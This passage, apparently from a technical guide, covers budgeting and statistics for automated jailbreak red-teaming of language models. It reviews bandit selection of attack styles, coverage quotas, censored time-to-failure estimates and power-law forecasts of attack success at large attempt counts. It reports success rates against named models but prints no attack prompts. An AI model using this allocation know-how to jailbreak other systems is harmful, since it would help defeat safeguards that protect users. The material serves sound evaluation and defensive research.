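Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, measured it among ten attack styles. They trained a separate attack generator for each style and used a bandit method to choose a generator for each attempt. They compared two bandit rules. The ε-greedy rule chose at random 10% of the time. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus to each style's success rate that shrinks as the style gets more trials, so it keeps returning to styles with few trials.

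Against Llama-3.1-8B, the ε-greedy rule used one style for 75.7% of its attempts, while UCB used no style for more than 17.2%. Spreading attempts across styles did not necessarily lower the success rate over ten attempts. Against GPT-4o, UCB reached 93.3% and ε-greedy 85.6%, although ε-greedy was ahead on the first attempt. Any response without certain refusal phrases counted as a success, so these rates may include harmless responses.

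In another comparison, concentrating attempts on fewer styles raised the success rate only slightly. With the same trained generators, the first-attempt success rate against Llama-3.1-8B was 55.8% when styles were chosen evenly and 58.7% with the ε-greedy rule, a gain of about three percentage points. The ε-greedy rule also made the attempts much less varied. Ziakas and colleagues measured how evenly the styles were used with normalized entropy, which is 1 for a perfectly even split and 0 when every attempt uses one style. It fell from 0.98 to 0.67.

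They suggest that the style with the largest share of attempts shows where a target is most vulnerable, but their figures give reason for caution. On three of the four targets, the two rules used different styles most often. Against GPT-3.5-turbo, ε-greedy used one style for 71.3% of attempts, while UCB used that style for only 10.3% and used another most often. Early luck can make a style the most used, so a tester who wants to compare styles should give each one a fixed number of attempts on the same items.

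*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied collapse among requests. Its system chose combinations from about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 attack tactics. In each of 10,000 trials, it used a form of Thompson sampling to pick the most promising of 500 random combinations. A small neural network predicted success from the meaning of the texts, including for combinations the system had never tried. One setting favored exploration and another favored past successes.

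The table gives the number of successes, with the number of distinct requests among them in brackets.

| Target | Random choice | Favoring exploration | Favoring past successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
| Llama-3-70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

Favoring past successes gave the most successes on every target, but fewer distinct requests than favoring exploration. On Llama-3-70B, it produced almost three times as many successes but about 20% fewer distinct requests. The successful requests were also more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.240 compared with 0.152. Favoring exploration is therefore better for a tester who wants to find as many distinct failing requests as possible, despite its lower success rate. Zymet and colleagues point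 out that narrowing in quickly can also be useful, for example when developers are repairing a model and want to keep testing its weak areas.

The system already never reused a combination that had succeeded. This didn't prevent collapse, because it could still pair the same request with another tactic or switch to a similar request. Blocking exact repeats is worth doing, but the tester also has to decide which successes count as the same finding.

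### Paying only for new findings

One remedy is to have the bandit method count only new failures. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) addresses a similar problem in power grids, where operators have a few minutes to find as many dangerous faults as possible among more than 100,000 candidates. Its method, Good-UCB, chooses which of several imperfect candidate generators to use next and gives no reward for finding the same fault twice.

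The method needs an estimate of how likely each generator is to produce something new. It uses a formula that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

chance of a new finding ≈ findings seen exactly once / number of trials.

Many findings probably remain undiscovered if many of those seen so far have appeared only once, and few if each has appeared several times.

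In adversarial testing, each generator could be an attack type. Suppose type X has produced 40 failures in 100 attempts, all of three kinds that have each appeared many times. Type Y has produced six failures in 100 attempts, and four of them are the only examples of their kind. A method that counts successes would choose X, because its success rate is 0.40 and Y's is 0.06. The Good-Turing estimate is 0 for X and 0.04 for Y, so Good-UCB would choose Y.

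Good-UCB also adds a bonus that is larger for options with fewer trials. In the example, X and Y get the same bonus because they have had the same number of trials. With the constant that Bubeck and colleagues use in one of their proofs, the bonus after 100 attempts on each type would be about 1.08, which is larger than any probability. In a small test, the rule would then mostly even out the number of attempts, so a tester would need a much smaller constant.

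An occasional bad choice does less lasting damage here than in an ordinary bandit problem. If the tester wastes attempts on X, the undiscovered failures of type Y can still be found later. But the method depends on how the tester groups failures. If every rewording counts as a new kind, repeats from X will look like discoveries. If the groups are too broad, the tester will abandon an attack type that could still produce different failures.

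### Coverage quotas

A coverage quota reserves a minimum number of attempts for each part of the test, whatever the results so far. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) provides a suitable grid, with risk categories such as violent crime along one side and attack styles along the other. A tester can require a few attempts in every cell, then use an adaptive rule to divide the rest of the budget.

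Quotas take many attempts to catch less common weaknesses. With ten risk categories and ten attack styles, five attempts per combination add up to 500. If 10% of attempts at a combination succeed, five attempts have a 41% chance of finding at least one failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes 29 attempts per combination, or 2,900 in total. A tester with 2,000 attempts might first make five per combination, then set a larger minimum for each risk category across all its styles. This would stop an easy category from taking the entire budget without requiring the same number of attempts for every combination.

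A diversity term is more flexible than a quota. It adds credit for an attempt that differs from earlier ones, or subtracts credit for one that resembles a past success. The guided ranking in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* includes a simple version, an instruction to avoid placing near-identical attacks together at the top when similarly promising alternatives exist. The researchers did not test the ranking without this instruction, so its effect is unknown. If the credit for being different is too large, the tester will use attempts on unusual attacks that never work. A quota has no weight to tune, but the tester still has to choose the minimum.

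The tester should also record how attempts and failures are spread across the grid during the test. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate, because models that learn from their own narrowed output can gradually lose the rarer kinds of attack. If the success rate rises while the number of active cells falls, that is a sign of collapse, and the tester can respond by raising the quotas. The quotas and the record won't reveal failures that fit no cell, so the tester should also read a sample of the failures and add cells where the grid has gaps.

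## When to stop testing an item that has not failed

Some items will still show no failures when the budget runs low, however well the tester spreads the attempts. Stopping tests on one of them frees attempts for the others, but the tester then won't learn whether or when it would have failed. This does little harm if the tester only wants a list of failures, but it matters much more if the tester wants to report how often or how soon items fail.

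For discovery, the tester can decide how many attempts one more failing item is worth. If it is worth up to 200, the next attempt on an item is worth making only while the item's expected p is above 1/200. With the Beta(0.4, 4) prior used earlier, the expected p falls below that threshold after 76 clean attempts. If the tester believes that half the items cannot fail, 22 clean attempts are enough. Looking only one attempt ahead is safe here, as it was for the greedy rule. But a near miss can raise the expected p, so a tester who scores near misses should be ready to reopen an item.

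### Three kinds of cap

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed cap, like the 50 attempts per item in the earlier list of 100. The results are easy to report, since a cap of 50 gives ASR@50 directly. But a low cap can favor the attack that works fastest over the one that would eventually succeed most often. *MT-JailBench* (2026) limited five conversational attacks to ten interactions in total, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The attacks differed substantially in how much they depended on their search budget.

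A tester can also cap the attempts on each item in advance, based on the item's text or other models' results, so one item might get 10 attempts and another 1,000. This puts long runs where they are most useful, but stopping an item at 10 attempts gives no direct evidence about what would happen at 100.

The tester can instead revise the cap during the run, based on the target's responses. The greedy rule for discovery works this way, since each attempt without a failure lowers the item's priority for the next attempt. Revising the cap is an efficient way to find failures, but it makes failure rates hard to estimate, because the number of attempts on an item depends on the results of earlier ones.

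### Censoring and time to failure

An item's time to failure is the number of the attempt on which it first fails. If the tester stops before then, the time is censored, meaning the tester knows only that it exceeds the number of attempts made.

| Item | Cap | Result | Time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Failed on attempt 3 | 3 |
| B | 50 | Failed on attempt 41 | 41 |
| C | 50 | No failure | More than 50 |
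| D | 10 | No failure | More than 10 |

The two known times average 22 attempts. This underestimates the average for all four items because it leaves out the ones that last longest.

ASR@50 is also uncertain, because nobody knows whether item D would have failed between attempts 11 and 50. Counting D as safe gives 50%, and leaving it out gives 67%. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool in medical statistics since 1958, includes D only for the ten attempts the tester ran. Three of the four items survived the first ten attempts. Of the two that the tester kept running, one survived the next forty. The estimated share that would survive 50 attempts is 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%, so the estimated ASR@50 is 62.5%.

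This assumes that D would have done about as well as B and C after attempt 10. That is reasonable if the tester chose D's cap at random, but not if the tester gave up on D because its responses looked hopeless.

### Running a prompt to the end or not at all

Davidov and colleagues build a testing method on this idea. They call the number of responses needed to get the first unsafe one the time-to-unsafe-sampling. The method aims to set a lower bound on this number for each new prompt, so that about 90% of prompts do not fail before their bound.

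The method relies on quantiles. A prompt's 10% quantile is the number of attempts by which its chance of having failed reaches 10%. If attempts are independent, the quantile at level τ is

log(1 − τ) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

For p = 0.001, the 10% quantile is 106 attempts. A tester who knew every p could use the 10% quantiles as the bounds, but in practice a model has to predict them, and its predictions may be wrong. The method therefore checks and corrects them:

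1. Train a model on prompts with many responses each, so that it can predict any quantile from a prompt's text.
2. Take a fresh set of prompts, the calibration set. For each one, predict the quantile at a generous level, such as 20%. This is the prompt's cost in attempts.
3. Decide at random whether to run each prompt. With probability π, make attempts until the first failure or until the cost is reached. Otherwise, make none.
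4. Give each prompt that was run a weight of 1/π, so that it also stands for similar prompts that were not. At each level up to 20%, estimate the share of prompts that fail before their predicted quantile.
5. Find the highest level at which this share is no more than 10%, with no lower level exceeding 10% either. Use the predicted quantiles at that level as the bounds.

Suppose the predictions are too optimistic, so that 16% of prompts fail before their predicted 10% quantile and 10% fail before their predicted 6% quantile. The method then uses the 6% level instead of the 10% level. For a prompt with a predicted p of 0.001, this lowers the bound from 106 attempts to 62. The method computes a new prompt's bound from a prediction based on its text, without making any attempts.

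The all-or-nothing draw in step 3 avoids waste. The goal of each run is to find out whether the prompt lasts until its predicted quantile, so stopping earlier leaves that unresolved and continuing past that point adds nothing to the answer.

### Why the chance of a run follows a square root

The tester still has to choose π for each prompt. A small π saves attempts but produces a large weight, and a few prompts with large weights can dominate the estimate. If every prompt has the same chance of failing before its predicted quantile, the variance of the estimated share rises in a straight line with the average weight. Davidov and colleagues therefore minimise

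the average of 1/π, subject to: the sum of cost × π is at most the budget, and no π is above 1.

This is a convex programme, a type of problem in which any local optimum is also the best overall, so a computer can solve it reliably. The form of the solution follows from a balancing argument like the one for Neyman allocation. Raising a prompt's π by a small amount d uses d × cost more attempts on average and lowers its weight by about d/π². The reduction in weight per attempt is therefore

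1 / (cost × π²).

If this were larger for one prompt than for another, moving some of the budget to it would lower the average weight. At the best split it is equal for all prompts with π below 1, so π² is proportional to 1/cost, and

π ∝ 1/√cost.

A prompt that uses four times as much of the budget per run gets half the chance of being run. If the formula gives a prompt a chance π above 1, the tester sets π to 1 and divides the remaining budget among the other prompts.

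If two prompts take 10 and 1,000 attempts to test and the budget is 200 attempts, the square-root rule alone would give them π = 1.82 and π = 0.18. A probability can't exceed 1, so the first prompt gets π = 1 and uses 10 attempts. The remaining 190 attempts allow a 0.19 chance of running the second. The table compares this with three other ways to use the same budget.

| Rule | π, cheap prompt | π, expensive prompt | Average weight |
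|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, capped at 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 3.1 |
| Same chance for both | 0.198 | 0.198 | 5.1 |
| Up to 100 attempts each on average | 1 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Random caps that ignore the prompt | 0.91 | 0.00004 | About 11,500 |

The third rule, one of the baselines that Davidov and colleagues tested, leaves 90 of the 200 attempts unused because the prompt that needs few attempts can't use its full share. The last row shows their naive allocation, which draws every cap from the same distribution. With an average cap of 100, a prompt almost never gets 1,000 attempts, and one that does counts as about 23,000 prompts.

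The tester stays within the budget only on average. In this example, the tester plans 10 attempts 81% of the time and 1,010 the rest of the time. Over thousands of prompts these differences mostly cancel out, and the tester makes fewer attempts than planned because runs stop at the first failure.

### The experiment with toxic completions

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences split in half. The target model, Llama 3.2 1B, completed each sentence from its first half, and an automatic classifier judged whether the completion was toxic. The researchers generated about 30 million responses. They aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of prompts would not fail before their bound, and repeated the calibration five times.

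The naive allocation's bounds varied widely and missed the target when the budget was small. The optimised allocation stayed close to 90% at every budget and varied little between runs. Its bounds also rose with the budget and ended higher than those from the uncorrected predictions, which were too cautious. In a simulation with 100,000 artificial prompts, the optimised allocation again stayed near 90% and varied less than any alternative.

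These results are good evidence that the allocation works, but the budget in the comparison covers only the calibration set. Training the predictor took 500 responses for each of about 49,700 prompts, roughly 25 million in total. A tester without a large stock of earlier results would have to generate those as well. The experiments also used a small model completing sentences, with no attacker, although the theory allows attempts on the same prompt to depend on one another, as they do when an attacker learns from each response.

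To prevent huge weights, the method also caps every predicted quantile, and therefore every bound, at twice the average budget per prompt in this experiment. With 10 attempts per prompt, no bound could be above 20, and with 1,200 none could be above 2,400. A prompt that fails once in a million attempts has a 10% quantile of about 105,000, so its bound would be valid but far too low to be informative, and would look the same as the bound for a prompt that cannot fail.

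The formal guarantee also needs a large calibration set. With n calibration prompts and a largest possible weight of γ, coverage may fall short of the target by up to

√((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n),

where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee does not hold. The experiment had about 19,900 calibration prompts and a largest weight of 2. With δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees about 86% coverage for a 90% target. With 400 prompts, the size of HarmBench, it guarantees only about 59%. Actual coverage may be much better than that, but a tester with a few hundred items can't rely on the guarantee to show it.

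### Why the tester may not change a cap mid-run

The weights are correct only if a prompt's cap does not depend on how its attempts turn out. The cap can depend on anything the tester knows beforehand, including the prompt's text. The tester can also stop at the first failure, because that doesn't change the cap. But extending a run because the target seems close to failing, or cutting one short because it keeps refusing, makes the weights incorrect.

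Suppose 100 prompts look alike in advance. Half produce near misses early and then fail on attempt 15, while the other half never fail. The tester makes ten attempts on every prompt and plans to continue a random 50 of them to attempt 20, counting each failure twice. About 25 would fail, so the estimate would be close to the correct total of 50 failing prompts. If the tester instead continues the 50 prompts with near misses, all 50 fail and the estimate is 100.

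This restriction is serious for adversarial testing because the responses so far often best predict later ones. A tester who only wants to find failures can ignore it and keep testing items that have come close to failing, but one who also wants a valid estimate has to find a way to use the responses without basing every decision on them.

### Adjusting during a conversation

*How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) addresses this problem with DAPRO, a method designed for multi-turn conversations. DAPRO can adjust the budget during a conversation.

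In general, weights can remain valid under such adjustments if the tester makes each decision by a random draw. The tester may use the responses so far to set the probability of continuing, but must record that probability. A run's weight is then 1 divided by the product of the probabilities for all the draws it has passed.

Suppose 100 conversations have reached turn 20 without a failure. The target has come close to failing in 20 of them and has flatly refused every time in the other 80. The tester continues all 20 close ones to turn 50, along with a random 20 of the 80. Ten of the close ones fail, and so does one of the random 20. That one failure has a weight of 4 because its conversation had a one-in-four chance of being continued, so the estimate is 10 + 4 = 14 failures among the 100 conversations between turns 20 and 50. This takes at most 1,200 further turns, compared with up to 3,000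 for continuing all 100.

Counting the 60 stopped conversations as safe would have given 11 failures. The weighted estimate avoids that bias but is noisier, since one more or one fewer failure among the random 20 changes it by four. If the tester had stopped every conversation that had flat refusals, weighting could not have corrected the bias, because that group would have had no later results.

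Choosing these probabilities well requires a forecast that updates during the conversation. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, describe a suitable model, trained on conversations of up to 200 turns. After each turn, it estimates the chance that the event of interest will happen at each later turn.

### Allocating over a stream of tasks

Lotan and colleagues use forecasts for a different problem, in which tasks arrive one at a time and the tester can't see the whole list in advance. Their method, PROBE, predicts an upper bound on the number of steps an AI agent will need to complete each task. The bound should be high enough for 90% of tasks. The researchers point out that the same framework can track undesirable events, such as unsafe behavior.

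Before each task, PROBE sets a bound and a probability π. With probability π, it runs the agent until the agent succeeds or reaches the bound. Otherwise, it skips the task. The budget is an average number of steps per task, and steps that earlier tasks don't use can go to later ones. Within those limits, PROBE chooses the π that it predicts will leave the smallest shortfall in coverage. Earlier results can change the next bound and the next π, but the bound for an evaluation run stays fixed once the run starts.

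PROBE adjusts its bounds after each task. A task that runs past its bound counts as a miss and raises later bounds, while a success within the bound lowers them. With π = 0.2, each miss has to count five times to make up for the misses that go unseen in skipped tasks. If skipped tasks count as zero, the bounds drift down for several tasks in a row and then jump when a miss appears.

PROBE smooths this by using the predicted chance of a miss, ρ, for each skipped task. The feedback is

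miss/π + ρ × (1 − run/π),

where "run" is 1 if the task ran and 0 if it was skipped, and "miss" is 1 if the agent ran to the bound without succeeding. With π = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, a skipped task gives 0.1, a success gives −0.4 and a miss gives 4.6. The added term averages zero whatever the value of ρ, so a poor prediction makes the feedback noisier without biasing it.

Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on records of agents working on software problems, with an average budget of 15 steps per task. The table gives results for a 90% target, averaged over ten runs of 1,000 tasks.

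| Method | Tasks within the bound | Average bound, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected predictions | 82% | 80 |
| Weighted feedback | 84% | 85 |
| Weighted feedback, plus a penalty for each skipped task | 97% | 258 |
| PROBE | 89% | 113 |

PROBE came closest to the target, with bounds less than half those of the penalised version. The budget was enough to run only about one task in eight to its bound. But Lotan and colleagues did not test the allocation rule separately from the improved feedback, so the results don't show how much the choice of π improved the bounds.

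The outcome they measured was also simpler than time to success. It was the length of the recorded run, which was finite for every task whether or not the agent solved the problem. In an adversarial test, an item that cannot fail has no finite time to failure, so no finite upper bound can hold for it. If 60 of 100 items cannot fail, an upper bound on time to failure can hold for at most 40% of the items. A lower bound like the one Davidov and colleagues use avoids this problem, because an item that never fails always outlasts it.

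PROBE does have one advantage when attacks keep changing during a test. The guarantee of Davidov and colleagues requires new prompts to come from the same population as the calibration prompts, while PROBE's allows the tasks to change over time. However, the coverage PROBE guarantees can again be below the target by an amount that depends on the results.

### Averages and unreliable judges

All of these guarantees apply to an average over many items. If 90% of prompts outlast their bounds, the other 10% could all be requests on one dangerous subject. Davidov and colleagues warn against picking out the prompts with the highest or lowest bounds and assuming that the 90% still holds for them. A tester who sorts the items by bound and drops those that seem safest makes this mistake. The bounds can help a tester decide where to look first, but they don't show that it is safe to stop testing any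 particular item, or any group chosen by its bounds.

The methods also assume a reliable judge, and long runs are especially sensitive to false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, an item that cannot fail has a 63% chance of being recorded as failing within 1,000 attempts. Missed failures make items look safer than they are. A judge that misses half of all real failures doubles the average number of attempts needed to record the first one.

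Davidov and colleagues treated their classifier's verdicts as correct, because people could not have labelled millions of responses. A tester who stops at the first failure has far fewer verdicts to check, since each item has at most one reported failure at a time. If a person finds a reported failure is false, the run can continue from where it stopped, up to its original cap. These checks won't reveal failures the judge missed, so the tester also needs to read a random sample of the responses marked safe.

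## Predicting failures at larger budgets than were tested

A tester who has made 100 attempts on each item may want to know what an attacker would achieve with 10,000. Running that many often exceeds the testing budget, so the tester has to extrapolate. The forecast depends mostly on the items that have not failed yet, which the tester knows least about.

### Why the unbroken items matter most

An item is unbroken if it has not failed in the attempts so far, so the unbroken share after N attempts is 1 − ASR@N. As the split for large k showed, ASR@1000 depends mainly on how many items have p of about 0.001 or less, and nearly all of those items have no failures in a pilot of 20 attempts.

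Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a short test can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests from Souly and colleagues to five small open models, with no attack applied. The table compares one response per request, generated without random word choice, to 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request.

| Model | Requests failed with one response | Requests failed at least once in 10,000 |
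|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The order of the models also changed. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more after about 1,000 responses per request. Some of the failures in the last column may be judge errors, since even rare false alarms add up over 10,000 responses. But such errors can't easily explain why the same judge found failures on 74% of requests for one model and 18% for another.

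### From a Beta distribution to a power law

Feng and colleagues derive a formula for extrapolating such results, which they use in a method called SABER. It assumes that p varies across items according to a Beta(α, β) distribution. A randomly chosen item then gets through its first attempt with probability β/(α + β). If it does, it gets through the next with probability (β + 1)/(α + β + 1), and so on. The expected unbroken share after N attempts is the product of N such fractions:

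β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1).

Each fraction is slightly below 1. After j attempts the next one equals 1 − α/(α + β + j), which is close to 1 − α/j when j is large. The logarithm of the product therefore falls by about α/j at each step, and the sum of 1/j up to N grows like the logarithm of N. This gives

unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−α),

where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

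The exponent depends only on α because α controls how items are distributed near p = 0. An item usually survives N attempts only if its p is below about 1/N. Under a Beta distribution, the share of items with p below a small number x is proportional to x^α, so the share below 1/N is proportional to N^(−α).

Knowing the share of items unbroken after 100 attempts each is not enough to predict the share after 10,000, because the prediction also depends on α, and Feng and colleagues' fitted values of α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. Suppose half the items are unbroken after 100 attempts each. If α = 0.4, making 10,000 attempts on each multiplies the unbroken share by 100^(−0.4), or 0.16, which leaves about 8% unbroken. The same increase would leave 25% unbroken if α = 0.15 and less than 0.1% if α = 1.44.

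When α is small, risk grows slowly at large N. Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one passage, but their formula for the attempts needed to reach a target ASR gives a larger number when α is smaller. In the example, breaking 95% of the items takes about 32,000 attempts per item with α = 0.4 and 1,000 with α = 1.

### How well SABER predicts

SABER estimates α from the number of failures on each item in n attempts, then starts the curve from the unbroken share observed at that point:

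1 − ASR@N = (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, using all 12 combinations of three published attacks, two targets (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to measure the true ASR@1000. They then predicted ASR@1000 using only 100 of those attempts per request, drawn at random.

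The baseline calculates the chance of at least one failure in N attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the request's observed failure rate. If a request had no failures in 100 attempts, the baseline assumes it can never fail, so it predicts too few failures. In the case with SABER's largest error, the true ASR@1000 was 88.6%, while SABER predicted 82.5% and the baseline predicted 67.0%.

The abstract gives SABER's mean absolute error as 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the results for the 12 combinations average 1.66, so the abstract's figure is the one to use. In a separate analysis in the same paper, with the same numbers of attempts, the error is 1.8 for SABER and 9.4 for the baseline. The baseline's error is therefore about five times SABER's in that analysis, instead of seven times.

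These are good results for a forecast, but they cover only a tenfold extrapolation, from 100 attempts to 1,000. In ten of the 12 combinations, the true ASR@1000 was above 87%, which leaves little room for a large error. An error of a few points matters more when estimating how many items remain unbroken. In its worst case, SABER predicted that 17.5% would be unbroken when the true figure was 11.4%. Feng and colleagues report that SABER's remaining errors are more often underestimates of ASR, which make a model look safer than it is.

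The Beta distribution itself passed their statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations. They say it did not pass in the other three partly because too many requests almost never or almost always failed.

### Two attacks that swap places

The same experiment shows why a tester should not choose an attack by its success rate on the first attempt. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM started ahead of one called text augmentation but had fallen behind by the 15th attempt. At 1,000 attempts, ADV-LLM had succeeded on 75% of the requests and text augmentation on 93%.

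The fitted distributions explain the reversal. ADV-LLM's is Beta(0.16, 0.44), with an average p of 0.27, and text augmentation's is Beta(0.37, 2.14), with an average p of 0.15. ADV-LLM works very reliably on some requests and almost never on many others, so its average p is high but its α is low. Text augmentation succeeds less often per attempt but has some chance on more of the requests. A developer worried about persistent attackers would learn more from text augmentation, even though ADV-LLM would look stronger in a comparison with few attempts.

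### Fitting the curve to uneven attempts

Adaptive testing leaves some items with three attempts and others with 300. Kazdan and colleagues handle this by fitting a beta-binomial distribution, which gives the chance of seeing s failures in b attempts when an item's failure probability p is drawn from a Beta(α, β) distribution. For each candidate α and β, they multiply together the probabilities of every item's actual record, then choose the pair with the largest product. An item with three attempts then influences the fit less than one with 300, and the method doesn't treat zero failures in three attempts as p = 0.

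SABER uses the same kind of fit. Kazdan and colleagues add a rule that chooses the next item to try from those with the fewest failures, picking the one with the fewest attempts. Until every item has failed once, this is the same cycle as the elimination rule for discovery. They motivate the rule with their Lemma 1, which puts most of the attempts on items with small p when k is large. Choosing items adaptively doesn't distort the fit, because the rule uses only earlier results, which the fit already includes. This would no longer be guaranteed if a tester also used near misses to decide which items to continue, because the beta-binomial fit ignores them.

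The data came from two earlier studies, with 10,000 recorded attempts on each of 100 to 200 problems. The problems came from programming contests, a mathematics test and AdvBench. A "success" is a correct answer on the programming and mathematics problems, and a harmful response on AdvBench. In the main comparison, each method used 10,000 attempts in total, fewer than 100 per problem on average, to forecast the share of problems that would be solved within up to 1,000 attempts each.

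One alternative, regression, fits a straight line to the success rates at small k on logarithmic scales and extends it. Its forecasts often exceeded 100%. The points it fits all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and the trend at small k may not continue at large k. The other alternative also fits a Beta distribution, but only after sorting the observed success rates into bins. It consistently underestimated success at large k. Kazdan and colleagues' forecasts were the closest to the true values across the models and datasets.

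That comparison changes both the forecasting method and the sampling rule, because the alternatives used equal numbers of attempts per problem while the new method used the hardest-first rule. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that they found it difficult to isolate the benefit of the sampling rule on their real data, so they used synthetic problems. In one test, they spread the values of p for 64 problems evenly between 0 and 1 and used 256 attempts in total to forecast results at 1,000 attempts per problem. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

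| Fit | Equal attempts | Hardest first |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Beta with bins | 17 | 5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the better fit. The hardest-first rule helps the older method a lot, but the uncertainty ranges for the two beta-binomial results overlap. This test also suits the beta-binomial fit unusually well, because an even spread between 0 and 1 is a Beta distribution, Beta(1, 1).

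The rule helped most when a few very hard problems were mixed with many easy ones. When most problems were hard, it made little difference, because few were solved early enough to free up attempts. A safety test of a robust model is more like the second case, so the rule will probably help less there.

### A ceiling the Beta distribution can't show

The N^(−α) law does not account for items that cannot fail. A Beta distribution assigns zero probability to p = 0, so under the law every item eventually fails and ASR approaches 100%. If 30% of the items cannot fail, ASR cannot exceed 70%.

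A forecast can miss this ceiling even when it fits the early results perfectly. Suppose 30 of 100 items have p = 0 and the other 70 have values of p that follow Beta(0.4, 4). The table compares the expected ASR with a forecast that models the share of unbroken items as a power law and matches the results at 10 and 100 attempts exactly.

| Attempts per item | Expected ASR | Power-law forecast |
|---|---|---|
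| 10 | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 100 | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| 1,000 | 62.6% | 67.1% |
| 10,000 | 67.0% | 77.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 69.5% | 89.8% |

A full Beta fit would give somewhat different numbers, but it would also rise toward 100%. The forecast is off by 20 points at a million attempts, but by only 4.5 points at 1,000, about as much as chance could produce with a sample of 100 items. A tenfold extrapolation like SABER's is therefore too short to rule out the problem.

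Some of Feng and colleagues' combinations can't have included many impossible requests, since nearly all the requests produced failures within 1,000 attempts. ADV-LLM's 75% success rate against GPT-4.1-mini is harder to interpret. With more attempts, it might slowly succeed on the remaining quarter of requests, as the fitted α of 0.16 implies, or it might never do so. Text augmentation succeeded on 93% of the same requests under the same judge, so most of that quarter can be broken, though perhaps not by ADV-LLM.

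A power law can also err in the opposite direction, by overestimating the share of items that stay unbroken. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, replace the Beta assumption with a more general one about the safest items. If no item's p is below some positive minimum, the unbroken share eventually falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. With a minimum of 0.01, for example, at most 0.004% of items would be unbroken after 1,000 attempts. They found this kind of departure from the power law when they used a strong attack on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, while results for a stronger GPT model stayed close to the power law.

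| Safest items | Unbroken share at large N |
|---|---|
| Some have p = 0 | Levels off at the share of those items |
| p gets arbitrarily close to 0 | Falls as a power of N |
| Every p is above some minimum | Falls exponentially |

A pilot shows which of the three shapes applies only if it is long enough to reach the safest items. Otherwise, the tester has to assume a shape, and the forecast at very large N depends on that choice.

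### Where hardest-first sampling sends the attempts

Kazdan and colleagues prove that their fit converges to the best available Beta distribution as the budget grows, but the proof requires every item's p to be above zero. If even one item has a p of zero, the lowest failure count stays at zero, so the rule never returns to any item that has failed.

Suppose 30 items cannot fail and the other 70 each have a 0.3 chance of failing on each attempt. Getting one failure from each of the 70 takes about 233 attempts in total. If the budget is 10,000 attempts, the remaining 9,767, or 98% of the total, go to the 30 items that cannot fail, about 326 each.

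These attempts have some use for forecasting. Kazdan and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 problems, half with p = 0.3 and half with p = 0. With equal sampling, the forecast for 1,000 attempts was too high and improved slowly as the budget grew. With hardest-first sampling, it quickly approached the correct 50%. Long runs of attempts without a failure push the fitted α toward zero, which flattens the curve over the range of interest. But the tester uses thousands of attempts to learn that these items are very unlikely to fail, and those attempts find no new failures.

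### Remedies for impossible items

The most direct repair is to add a separate share of impossible items, π, to the model:

ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − C × N^(−α)).

Feng and colleagues derive this extension but do not test it. Kazdan and colleagues plot forecasts from a similar model for all three of their datasets, but their main method is still the plain Beta fit. π is hard to estimate because, after 100 attempts with no failure, an item with p = 0.0001 looks the same as one with p = 0. The data may therefore fit a large π and a large α about as well as π = 0 and a small α. A tester who can't decide between them should publish both forecasts, which in the example above are 67% and 78% for 10,000 attempts.

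Checking the items can provide evidence that the attempts can't. If reading an item or running a positive control reveals a defect that makes failure impossible, the tester can set π for that item without further attempts. The Beta distribution then has to describe only the remaining items. Even if the control succeeds, the target's own p is still unknown.

A cap on attempts per item limits how many are wasted on defective items that the checks miss. In the example of 30 impossible items, a cap of 100 would reduce the attempts used on them from 9,767 to 3,000. The tester could use the other 6,767 on new items, which may improve the forecast more. In simulations with α = 0.4, β = 4 and 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 items. On real data with about 800 attempts, ten on each of 80 requests gave an average error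 of 2.98 points, compared with 3.42 for five on each of 159 and 3.46 for 20 on each of 40. With ten times as many attempts in total, the number per request made little difference.

However, a cap of 100 attempts provides little direct evidence about items with p far below 0.01, so the forecast for a million attempts relies almost entirely on the assumed shape. A reasonable compromise is to cap most items and run a random few of the unbroken ones much longer, to see whether they break at the rate the curve predicts.

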